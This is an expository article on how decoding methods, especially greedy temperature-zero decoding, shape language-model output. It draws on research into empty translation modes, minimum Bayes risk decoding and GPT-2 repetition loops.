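# Does a language model's output at temperature zero reflect what it learned, or the way the text was decoded?

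## How a model's probabilities become text, and what temperature zero does

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens or more. A much simpler procedure, separate from the network and called the decoding method, uses these probabilities to choose a token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network. This repeats until the decoding method chooses a special token that marks the end.

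Most decoding methods have a setting, the temperature, that controls how strongly they favour likely tokens. At temperature zero, the method always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. Researchers often report that answer as the model's answer, and for many questions this does no harm. But text decoded at temperature zero can also be empty, repeat one sentence endlessly, or always choose the same side of a question when the model's probabilities for each side are nearly equal. Such an output may reflect what the model learned in training or may be a product of the decoding method, and the output alone is not enough to tell which.

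### From scores to a token

For every token i in the vocabulary the network computes a score z_i, the token's logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the temperature T enters as a divisor:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 the formula gives the learned distribution, meaning the probabilities the trained model assigns. Any other temperature amounts to raising those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to one. Values below 1 widen the gaps between tokens, and values above 1 narrow them.

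Suppose only two tokens are possible, one with a probability of 52% and the other with 48%. Their ratio is about 1.083. At T = 0.1, the formula raises that ratio to the tenth power, giving 2.23, so the probabilities become roughly 69% and 31%.

| Temperature | Likelier token | Other token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 49% |
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.01 | 99.97% | 0.03% |
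| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software treats that setting as a special case and picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. It picks that token whether the model gave it 99% of the probability or only slightly more than the next token, so the output doesn't show how large the lead was.

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, objects to the common description of a language model as a machine that predicts the best next word. He argues that the model's output is the whole set of probabilities, and that picking one word from it is a separate decision with its own criterion of success. If a continuation is right in 45% of similar contexts, writing it every time over-represents it, and a decoder faithful to the model would write it 45% of the time.

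The faithful alternative to greedy decoding is to draw each token at random. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length one, cut into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the longest piece. If the pieces keep their original lengths, the procedure is temperature-one sampling. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. Temperature-one sampling, unlike greedy decoding, therefore produces complete texts at exactly the rates the model assigns to them, even though it draws only one token at a time. Sampling this way and counting the results shows what a model's distribution contains. A feature that appears at temperature zero but is absent or rare in those samples is a decoding artefact.

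Most products don't use pure sampling, because softmax gives every token some probability, including tens of thousands that make no sense in context. If these add up to 3% at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, the chance of never drawing one over 500 tokens is less than one in a million. A single bad draw can derail the rest of the text, because the model conditions on it. Top-k truncation addresses this by keeping only the k most likely tokens at each step and rescaling their probabilities before the draw. Top-p truncation, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set gets larger as the probability is spread over more tokens.

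Because of truncation, a product set to "temperature 1" may not sample from the model's full distribution. With p = 0.95, the decoder can discard up to 5% of the probability at each token. Some products also lower the temperature. Aboulalaâ reports that DeepSeek runs its web interface at T = 0.6.

### The likeliest token and the likeliest text

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, but the result may not be the most likely complete text, which is the mode of the distribution over complete outputs. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most likely continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. The most likely text that starts with A has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the most likely text that starts with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Greedy decoding picks A at the first step, so it cannot produce the mode,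 which starts with B.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, describe the idea that a low temperature sharpens the distribution over whole texts as a common misconception. To sharpen that distribution, one would raise the probability of every complete text to a power α greater than 1, then rescale once over all texts. They prove that the resulting "power distribution" differs from what sampling at temperature 1/α produces. The difference comes from the order of the steps. Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of all the texts that begin with a given token and then raises the sum to the power α, while the power distribution raises each text's probability first and adds afterwards. Low-temperature sampling therefore favors a token that begins many moderately probable texts more than the power distribution does.

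The A and B example shows how much the two can differ. At T = 0.1, sampling token by token starts with A about 98% of the time. If the rest of the probability after A splits into two continuations of 0.25 each, the power distribution with α = 10 starts with B about 86% of the time. The mode, which is the single most likely complete text, is also the most common output at temperature one, at 36 draws in 100. With token-by-token sampling, it falls to fewer than 2 in 100 at T = 0.1 and never appears at temperature zero.

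The gap is smaller at milder settings. In a two-token example in *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), answers that begin with a token whose continuations are all uncertain have a total probability of 0.213 under the power distribution at α = 2 and 0.308 at temperature 1/2. Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, prove that as the temperature tends to zero, token-level sampling converges on the greedy output, while sequence-level sampling converges on the text with the highest probability overall. They attribute the difference to rescaling probabilities to add up to one at every token, instead of once over complete texts. Rescaling at every token favours some texts for reasons unrelated to their own probabilities.

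Nobody can compute the sequence-level version directly for a real model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens. An older method, beam search, approximates the most probable text by extending several partial texts at once and keeping the most probable ones at each step. Newer methods try to sample from the power distribution, but Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that they do not reach this target with realistic amounts of computation. Instead, they end up keeping only the highest-scoring candidates.

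### Why the likeliest text can be an unusual one

Even a decoder that found the mode, the single most likely sequence, might return something quite unlike the model's ordinary output. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, with probability 0.6^100, or about 6.5 × 10^-23. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely, but there are about 1.4 × 10^28 such sequences and only one with 100 heads. About 97% of runs have between 50 and 70 heads, and a run of all heads is so unlikely that it will almost certainly never be seen.

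Real runs land in what information theory calls the typical set. The surprise of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the entropy of a source is its average surprise per symbol. A sequence belongs to the typical set if its own surprise per symbol is close to the entropy. For this coin, the entropy is 0.971 bits per flip. A run with 60 heads matches it exactly, but the mode, all heads, has only 0.737 bits per flip, which is too low for it to belong to the typical set.

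A greedy decoder applied to the coin would output heads 100 times. This is the most probable sequence, so the decoder hasn't missed it as it missed the text that began with B, but it is not a typical sequence. The same is true of language to the extent that its tokens are uncertain. Ordinary prose contains an occasional unlikely word, and Aboulalaâ places human writing in the typical set, neither as predictable as possible nor random. Text that takes the most likely option every time is more predictable than nearly anything in the model's training data. In some translation models, the most probable output is an empty sentence.

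How much this matters depends on how uncertain the model is. If a coin lands heads 99.9% of the time, about 90% of runs of 100 flips are all heads, so the most likely sequence is also a typical one. Similarly, a model that puts nearly all its probability on one short answer to a sum will give that answer at temperature zero and almost always at temperature one. Temperature-zero output differs more from typical samples when the output is long or the model's probability is spread over many answers.

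### Four places a strange output can come from

At temperature zero, a model could finish the sentence "Tomorrow's weather will be" with "dry" every time for several quite different reasons.

The texts the model learned from may nearly always have had "dry" in that place. The output then reflects the training distribution, which is how often words and texts occur in the material the model was trained to imitate. This can differ a good deal from how often each kind of weather occurs.

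The texts may instead have had "dry" and "wet" equally often, while the model ended up at 90 to 10. That would be an error in learning, a gap between the training distribution and the learned one. Training adjusts the network to give high probability to the tokens that actually follow in the corpus. Such gaps are expected because the corpus covers a tiny fraction of possible texts, so the model has to extrapolate most of the probabilities it assigns. Aboulalaâ points out that the errors also tend in one direction, because the training objective penalises a model severely for giving almost no probability to a text that occurs, but only indirectly for giving a little to texts that never do. Trained models therefore tend to spread too much probability over implausible continuations. Truncation counteracts this, so a decoding rule can sometimes bring the output closer to the training distribution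 than faithful sampling would.

In a third history, the model has no fault. The corpus was split 52 to 48 in favor of "dry", and the model learned that split accurately. The output is 100 to 0 only because greedy decoding picks the more likely word every time.

Last, rounding error may have decided which word was chosen. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order in which the hardware adds the terms. A split of 52 to 48 corresponds to a difference of 0.08 between two logits. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI hardware, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two logits of that size could round to the same number or swap order. Under temperature-one sampling, an error of 0.01 in a logit would shift a near-even split by about a quarter of a percentage point, too little to notice. Under greedy decoding,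 an error larger than the gap can change the word, and the model then computes every later token from a different text.

These causes can also combine. A slight error in learning might shift an even split to 52 to 48, and greedy decoding would then pick the more likely option every time, making the error look much larger than it is.

### What an assistant was trained to imitate

The term "training distribution" is clearest for a base model, which is trained only to predict text. For such a model, it means the frequencies in the pretraining corpus, which is mostly web pages, books and code. The assistants people use also go through post-training on example conversations, human preferences between answers, or rewards for correct solutions. Each of these changes the distribution from which the decoder samples.

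Training a model on examples replaces the texts it imitates with new ones. Often another model, the teacher, wrote these examples, so its decoding settings affect the data. If the teacher wrote its answers at a low temperature, a student that imitates them perfectly will be one-sided even at temperature one, because it has learned a distribution that the teacher's decoding made one-sided.

Training on rewards has no set of texts to match. In the standard formulation, which Talwar and colleagues set out, training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, and the ideal solution is

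π(x) ∝ π_base(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where x is a complete response, r(x) its reward, and β the weight of the penalty. Take two answers to which the base model gives 52% and 48%. If the first earns a reward higher by 1 and β is 0.5, the formula multiplies its relative weight by e², about 7.4, and the split becomes 89 to 11. That is now the learned distribution at temperature one. Someone who sampled the assistant and compared the result with web text would find a large discrepancy, and neither the decoder nor a failure of learning would be to blame.

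The reward can act like a temperature. Talwar and colleagues show that if the reward is the base model's log-probability for the response, suitably scaled, the formula yields exactly the power distribution. Researchers dispute how closely real reinforcement learning resembles this. Karan and Du review evidence that reward-trained models' answers cluster where the base model already assigned high probability, which would mean that post-training partly sharpens the base model's distribution. To the extent that it does, an assistant's output at temperature one is already more concentrated than its base model's, so lowering the temperature changes it less.

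A small experiment is consistent with that picture but doesn't establish it. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) gave three models 240 short arithmetic and variable-tracking problems, using greedy decoding and untruncated sampling at temperatures up to 1. Between greedy decoding and temperature 1, the scores of the two post-trained models barely changed, from 30.4% to 30.3% for Mixtral-8x7B and from 11.7% to 12.1% for Qwen2.5-3B. The score of the base model, OLMoE-7B, fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. Grover credits the stability to post-training, but the comparison included only one base model, which also used the fewest parameters per token and almost never followed the instruction to output a bare number.

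### Why evaluators chose temperature zero

Grover gives the usual practical reasons for testing at temperature zero: greedy decoding is reproducible and needs only one run, whereas he ran each of his sampled settings four times. Sampling also adds noise to the score. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 240 problems, the score from a single sampled run will vary with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points from sampling alone. Greedy decoding removes this variation in principle, though results at temperature zero can still differ between runs. Evaluators who score one output per question, a practice known as single-sample evaluation, therefore had good reason to use greedy decoding. For tasks with one right answer, it also seemed natural to ask for the answer to which the model gave the highest probability.

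Many leading commercial models no longer let developers choose the temperature. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, accepts only a temperature of 1.0 or no temperature setting. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the setting out. OpenAI had introduced a similar restriction earlier. A developer in the forum thread *GPT-5 models* posted the error message that GPT-5 mini returned for a temperature of 0.2. Google at first only advised against changing the setting. Its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance on complex reasoning.

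Google has since deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k for Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and all later models, effective July 21, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Future generations will return an error if a request contains these settings, but the two Flash models ignore them. An old evaluation script that sets the temperature to zero will therefore run on either Flash model without an error, and readers may mistake its results for greedy output.

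## Translation models whose most probable output is an empty sentence

Until 2019, studies of translation models only approximated the mode, the single most probable complete output. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) computed it exactly for each of 2,169 test sentences, using a network that translates English news into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the mode was the empty translation, meaning the token that ends the text with no words before it.

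Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think the network has learned badly, while others think decoding shouldn't search for the most probable output. According to a later argument, slightly noisy training data would make the empty sentence the most probable output even for a perfect network.

### Finding the mode without listing every text

Exact search has to rule out nearly all possible translations without scoring them. It can do this because every token has a probability below one, so adding a token always lowers the probability of the text.

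The search first runs an ordinary beam search to get one complete translation, and uses its probability as a threshold. It then builds texts token by token using depth-first search, which follows each branch as deep as it can before backing up. When a partial text's probability falls below the threshold, the search drops it along with every text that begins that way. When a complete text has a probability above the threshold, that probability becomes the new threshold. Once no branches are left, the most probable text found is certain to be the mode.

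Suppose beam search returned a translation with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the empty translation has a probability of 1 in 3,000. The method tries the end token first at every step, so it scores the empty translation almost immediately and from then on looks only for translations more probable than 1 in 3,000. If the network then gives some first token a probability of 0.2 and the next one 0.001, the pair has a probability of 1 in 5,000, so the search can discard every translation that begins with that pair.

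In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) found the most probable output for about half of their translation sentences with at most 1,000 runs of the network, but some sentences took 100,000 runs or more.

### Beam search does better because it fails

Stahlberg and Byrne compared the modes with the outputs of greedy decoding and a beam search that keeps ten candidates at each step. They scored all three with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

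| Decoding method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search gives usable translations because it misses the model's most probable output, the empty translation. It compares unfinished translations only with others at the same step. At the first step, it discards the empty translation because one-word beginnings are much more probable. The finished translations end up less probable than the empty one, because each added token lowers their probability, but by then beam search has already discarded the empty one.

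Widening the beam to 100 candidates only reduced the share of missed modes to 53.6%, and BLEU fell because the translations became too short. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the system needs "just the right amount of beam search errors", which they called highly unsatisfactory. The mode was also empty for 47.7% of sentences with a recurrent network and 25.8% with a larger, more accurate Transformer. Sentence length mattered too, and nearly every mode was empty for sentences of more than 40 tokens.

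### Is the model biased towards short outputs?

Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model for the empty translations. To check whether the problem went beyond empty outputs, they ruled out every translation shorter than a quarter of the source sentence and searched again. Many of the most probable translations were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source, so the model had a general bias towards short texts. They also tried length normalisation, a common remedy that divides a text's log-probability by its length. On the sentences where the slower search finished, this raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, but plain beam search scored 37.0 on the same sentences.

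In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) identified label smoothing, a training technique, as one source of the bias. Normally, the training target at each position gives all the probability to the token that comes next. Label smoothing takes a small share ε of that probability and spreads it over the whole vocabulary, including the end token. A network that fits these targets perfectly will therefore not match the frequencies of translations in the training corpus.

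Label smoothing has a small effect on each token, but the effect adds up over a sentence. In Shi and colleagues' example, the log-probability of a correct translation without label smoothing averages about -0.40 per token, or -8.0 for 20 tokens, which is higher than the empty translation's -8.94. Label smoothing lowers the average by about 0.05, which brings the 20-token translation to -9.0 and makes the empty translation more probable, even if the empty translation's own probability hasn't changed. Label smoothing raised the share of empty translations in all four translation directions they tested.

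Label smoothing can't be the whole cause, though. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar trained without it, and their translations still got worse as the beam widened.

### Is it a mistake to ask for the mode?

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, objected that the mode, the single most probable output, is poor evidence about the model. (MAP, or maximum a posteriori, decoding means choosing the mode.) A model with a short mode doesn't necessarily underestimate the average length of a translation, just as a biased coin whose most probable sequence of flips is all heads can still land tails. Eikema and Aziz argued that one should judge what a network has learned by drawing samples from it and comparing them with the data.

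They trained networks to translate in both directions between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and set aside 6,000 sentence pairs for each language pair. They then compared the human translations with samples drawn at temperature one and with beam search output. The samples matched the human translations reasonably well in length, word and word-pair frequencies, and word order. Beam search output was usually too short, and on nearly every measure it agreed least with the training data.

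The models also spread probability over a very large number of translations. Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples for each sentence and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations. On the held-out sentences, the total averaged between 16.4% and 57.8%, depending on the translation direction. On separate test sets it was 6.9% to 9.1% for German and below 1% for Sinhala and Nepali. For 87.3% of the Sinhala test sentences, all 1,000 English translations were different. When no translation is much more probable than the others, it is close to arbitrary which one ranks first.

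Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples for each held-out sentence. Between 7.2% and 29.1% of the sentences had at least one empty translation, and those had 1.2 on average, or roughly 1 to 3.5 empty translations per 10,000 samples overall. They didn't run exact search on their networks, but they accepted that the most likely translation was probably often empty. If so, frequent empty output under exact search would be a decoding artefact, since sampling rarely produces it.

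This doesn't rule out errors in what the model learned. A set of translations can have the right lengths and word frequencies and still contain many mistranslations. Single samples were also worse than beam search output, averaging 25.9 on held-out text against 29.4 on METEOR, another measure of agreement with a human translation. Eikema and Aziz replied that a random sample is a tool for examining the distribution, and nobody should expect it to be the best translation. That is fair, but the gap may also mean that the network gives too much probability to poor translations, which would be a different kind of learning error.

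Learning and decoding can both be partly responsible. If the training data contained no empty translations, giving the empty translation a probability of 3 in 10,000 is a tiny error in learning. Exact search turns that error into an empty output for half the sentences.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

As an alternative to the mode, Eikema and Aziz proposed minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method from speech recognition and translation. It picks the text that is most similar, on average, to everything else the model might have written:

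y* = argmax_h E[u(Y, h)]

Here h is a candidate translation, Y is a translation sampled from the model, and the utility u measures how similar the two are. Choosing the mode is the special case where u is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, so even a near-perfect paraphrase scores 0.

Suppose a model gives the empty translation a probability of 10% and each of twelve good paraphrases 7.5%, so the empty translation is the most probable output. Let the similarity be 1 between a text and itself, 0.7 between any two different paraphrases, and 0 between a paraphrase and the empty text. The empty translation then has an expected utility of 0.10 × 1 = 0.10, while each paraphrase has 0.075 × 1 + 0.825 × 0.7, or about 0.65. Choosing the output with the highest expected utility therefore selects a paraphrase.

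In practice, the method draws a few dozen samples and compares each with all the others. With 30 samples and METEOR as the similarity measure, it scored 30.2 on held-out text, slightly above beam search at 29.4. On English-to-German test sentences, it scored 31.5, below beam search at 34.9. The outputs were also scored with METEOR, which gives the method an advantage.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding has since become popular in translation, but it can fail when good answers differ in kind. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a support agent who must either list steps for fixing a router or draft an email asking for a replacement, but not both. The standard method chose a muddled answer that mixed the two, because it resembled both groups of samples. In the paper's tests, the chosen text was the best representative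 of its own group in fewer than half the cases. Grouping similar samples, or otherwise giving more weight to similarity of form, helped. Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses much more of the distribution than picking the mode does, but it still returns only one text, which may be unusual.

### A perfect model can have a bad mode

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argued that an empty mode needn't involve any error in learning. Suppose a sentence has N good translations, all equally likely. With probability ε, the training corpus contains one of M bad outputs instead, also equally likely. A network that learned this distribution perfectly would give each good translation a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad output ε/M. A bad output is the mode when

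ε/M > (1 − ε)/N, which simplifies to ε > 1/(1 + N/M)

For a short sentence with 20 good translations and 10 bad outputs, the threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or one third. The most probable output is a good translation unless more than a third of the corpus is noise, and a corpus that noisy would be useless anyway.

The threshold is much lower for longer texts. A scientific paper might have 2^100 good abstracts, from 100 independent choices between two wordings. With the same 10 bad outputs, the threshold falls to 10/2^100, or about 7.9 × 10^-30, and each further choice halves it. If only one training example in a trillion were bad, a perfect network would give each bad output a probability of 10^-13 and each good abstract about 8 × 10^-31. The mode would be bad, but sampling would produce a bad abstract only once in a trillion draws.

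Yoshida and colleagues use the term "low-entropy distractors" for outputs such as empty strings and copies of the source sentence. These outputs can be rare overall, but they take so few forms that each one is more probable than any particular good text. More varied noise, such as random spelling errors, mainly harms sampling instead.

Their measurements fit this account. In a Chinese-to-English model whose most probable output was empty for 57.7% of sentences, the probability of the empty translation fell as the source sentence got longer, but the empty translation was more often the most probable output. Longer sentences have more possible translations, so the probability of each one falls faster than that of the empty translation.

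Yoshida (2024) concedes in *Making the Most of your Model* that developers can filter empty translations out of the training data, and that a network that still gives them some probability has made an error. But Yoshida argues that filtering is harder than it looks, because training data also contain translations that break off too early. From these, a network may learn that a text can end anywhere, including at the start. Even if it learned never to return an empty text, the most probable output might be a single word followed by the end token, and that would be correct given the data.

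The argument shows that data alone can produce a bad mode, but not that data caused the bad mode in any particular model. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel report a case where the data were not the cause. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, to add a fifth sentence to four-sentence stories. The mode was empty for 28.7% of the stories, although the fine-tuning data were much cleaner than a translation corpus. They count this as an error in learning and suspect that fine-tuning had not fully overwritten what the base model had learned about where texts end. Whether the small probability of an empty text comes from noisy data or from such an error, the empty text becomes the mode when the remaining probability is spread over so many good texts that each is less probable than the empty one.

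### Empty modes in LLaMA-7B, and what lies beneath them

Yoshida and colleagues also reduced the memory that exact search needs, which let them run it on LLaMA-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model 1,000 instructions, and its most probable output was empty for 70.7% of them. The rate was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of the model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

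Fine-tuning on complete responses had made empty output much less probable. Its average probability was about 1 in 9,000 for LLaMA-7B and 1 in 400,000 for Guanaco, but it was still sometimes the mode. Some of the non-empty modes were also bad. LLaMA-7B's often repeated the prompt, Guanaco's were often a fragment of it, and Alpaca's was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 instructions. Most of the instructions with a non-empty LLaMA-7B mode asked for a single fact. Alpaca's and Guanaco's modes were generally empty for open-ended questions.

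If low-entropy distractors merely hide the good texts, then removing them should reveal a good mode. The researchers tested this by searching for the most probable text of a given length, which they call a length-conditional mode. For a headline about a bomb that killed four people in a Thai tourist area, the Chinese-to-English model gave these results:

| Length in tokens | Most probable translation | Probability |
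|---|---|---|
| Any | (empty) | 3.7 in 10,000 |
| 4 | Four people died | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| 8 | In Thailand, four people died. | 0.3 in 10,000 |
| 12 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | 0.7 in 10,000 |

Nearly all the translations were fluent when the length allowed a complete sentence, and the same was true of the story model's outputs. In one exception, a sentence about eight victims whose bodies had not been found had the eight-token mode "The remains of eight victims remained."

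When Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the output length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU, slightly above beam search at 37.0. This differs from their result with a minimum length because, with only a minimum, exact search can still choose a short text over a longer one. So the most probable text of the right length can be good, which counts against the view that high probability and good quality are simply at odds. A real system, though, wouldn't know the right length in advance.

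Exact search at a fixed length is slow, and Yoshida and colleagues ran it only up to 12 tokens. For longer sentences, they used a beam search guided by a small classifier that predicts how much text remains. With five candidates and the target length set to that of the human translation, this search found a more probable text than ordinary beam search for 62.5% of sentences and a less probable one for 26.4%. Its translations scored 63.9 on BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, compared with 59.9 for ordinary beam search.

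### Tasks with only one right answer

If the number of good answers matters this much, the most probable output should no longer be empty when there is only one good answer. In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) tested networks that put words into a required grammatical form. For example, given the German word *Bruder* (brother) and the instruction "genitive plural", the network should spell out *Brüder*. The networks were similar in design to translation networks, and the data covered 90 languages.

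The empty string was never the most probable output of the study's Transformer. Greedy decoding missed the most probable output in less than 1% of cases, compared with 63.1% for a translation network in the same study. This is consistent with Yoshida's formula, which implies that when there is one right answer and one bad output, the bad output becomes the most probable only if the noise rate is above one half.

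Grammar correction, where a sentence usually has few good corrections, gave a similar result. Stahlberg and colleagues trained the same kind of Transformer for that task and for translation. In grammar correction, the most probable output had an average probability of 40%, and beam search with more than ten candidates always found it. In translation, beam search with 500 candidates still missed it for more than 20% of sentences. Within each task, when human translators or correctors disagreed more about a sentence, greedy decoding missed the most probable output more often and the 100 most probable outputs covered less of the total probability.

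These results make it hard to blame neural networks in general, but they don't rule out errors in learning. Forster and colleagues also tested a neural version of the hidden Markov model, an older statistical method. Its most probable output was empty in 2.03% of cases overall and in 81.25% for Zarma, a West African language with only 56 training examples. Zarma inflection also has few right answers, so the likely cause there is too little training data. Forster and colleagues suggest that translation may suffer from the same shortage on a larger scale, because it is much harder to learn.

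### Approximate modes in newer models

Recent studies have approximated the most probable output of newer models and tested whether more probable answers are better. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, compared eight decoding methods on models from the Qwen and Olmo families, using questions in fields including mathematics, science, medicine and programming. One method drew up to 32 samples and kept the most probable. Another was beam search with up to three candidates and a correction for length.

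Across questions, more probable answers were usually more likely to be correct, mostly because a model tends to be more confident on questions it can solve. But among 32 answers to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero, except on a set of competition mathematics problems, where it was positive. Changing the settings of a decoding method nearly always produced more probable answers, but it didn't reliably improve accuracy.

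Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, found no benefit from beam search at any width when it ranked reasoning steps by the model's own probabilities. They tested three 7-billion-parameter models on 5,975 questions. Their explanation is that when scores are noisy, the top-scoring candidate is likely to be one whose score was raised by noise, and this problem gets worse as the number of candidates grows.

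The evidence is mixed on whether beam search improves translation. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) reports that beam search with five candidates consistently beat sampling in translators built on language models, but the sampling was truncated and ran at a temperature of 0.7. In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025), beam search with five candidates did worse than choosing the best of ten samples until the researchers trained the model to give better translations higher probabilities. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), widening the beam to seven candidates helped for only about half the languages. Beams this narrow usually stay far from the most probable output, so these results are compatible with those of exact search.

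### Why greedy decoding doesn't return the empty translation

Greedy decoding doesn't search for the most probable complete output, so the results of exact search are only indirect evidence about temperature zero. In Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment, greedy decoding never returned an empty translation.

Greedy decoding avoids the empty translation because it compares tokens rather than complete texts. For the headline about the bomb, the end token has a probability of 0.037% at the first step, which is higher than the probability of any complete translation. But the probability of "The" as the first token is the sum over all translations that begin with "The". Thousands of paraphrases, each less probable than the empty text, can easily have a higher total probability. A greedy decoder returns an empty text only if the end token is the most probable first token, in which case temperature-one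 samples would often be empty too.

In translation, greedy (temperature-zero) decoding usually produces neither the model's most probable output nor a random sample from the model. So we can't estimate how often greedy output is defective from the high rate at which the most probable output is empty. The absence of empty greedy translations also doesn't show that greedy output is typical of the model.

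## GPT-2 repeating itself when it always takes the likeliest word

Greedy decoding produces usable translations, partly because the source sentence limits what can come next. It does much worse on open-ended text, such as the continuation of a news story. In 2019, researchers reported that GPT-2 at temperature zero often wrote a few sensible sentences and then repeated one phrase until it reached the length limit. They called this neural text degeneration. The loops are a decoding artefact, because the model's temperature-one samples almost never contain them. Later experiments showed that training also matters, since some networks loop under greedy decoding while others produce good prose.

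### Greedy text is far more predictable than human text

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large the openings of web pages held out from its training data and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens. They counted a continuation as repetitive if the same phrase appeared at least three times in a row at its end. They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token. A perplexity of 10 means the text was about as hard to predict as draws from ten equally likely options.

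| Source of the text | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Texts ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Temperature-one sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Every row except the first uses the same network. Sampling from its full distribution produces loops about as rarely as human writers do, while always taking the most likely token produces them in nearly three quarters of cases. Beam search has a lower rate partly because wider beams produce shorter texts, which have less room for a loop.

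GPT-2 gives human text a much lower probability than greedy text. At the average perplexities in the table, a 200-token greedy passage is roughly 10^183 times as probable as a human one. A failed search therefore can't explain the repetition, since human text would be a natural candidate for any better, more probable text that the decoder missed. Even so, a greedy passage, like the run of 100 heads, almost never occurs in a sample.

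Token probabilities rise and fall in human text, as predictable words alternate with surprising ones, but stay close to one in a beam search loop. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that the variation in human text is a property of language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious and so would not write the most predictable text. They doubted that larger models trained with the same objective would solve the problem.

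GPT-2 did have an error in learning, but it made sampled text less predictable rather than more repetitive. If the model had matched its training distribution, its temperature-one samples would have had about the same perplexity as human text. Their perplexity was nearly twice as high, and one sample about stranded whales mentioned a "umidauda", apparently a kind of bird. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the many unlikely tokens and introduced nucleus sampling to discard them. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), Finlayson, Koller and colleagues proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has nonzero probability in the true distribution.

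### How a loop feeds itself

A loop continues only if the same token is the likeliest at the same point in each repetition, and repetition itself makes this more likely. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "I love oranges". If the text already contains that sentence and the model has again produced "I love", then "oranges" is more probable than it was the first time, because "I love" was followed by "oranges" earlier in the text. If "oranges" is now the likeliest token, the model completes a second copy, which makes a third more probable still.

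Xu and colleagues measured this by feeding a Transformer, similar in size to GPT-2 Large, one sentence repeated 100 times. They did this with 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. In the second copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than in the first. The probabilities kept rising with further copies, then levelled off. Even the random strings showed the effect, but the probabilities rose faster and higher for sentences that were more probable at the start.

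That last finding means greedy decoding is especially prone to repetition, because it produces probable sentences. In one case the network described a lunar crater and then wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" over and over. On average, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in its greedy continuations were duplicates, compared with 1.4% under nucleus sampling and 1.1% in human text.

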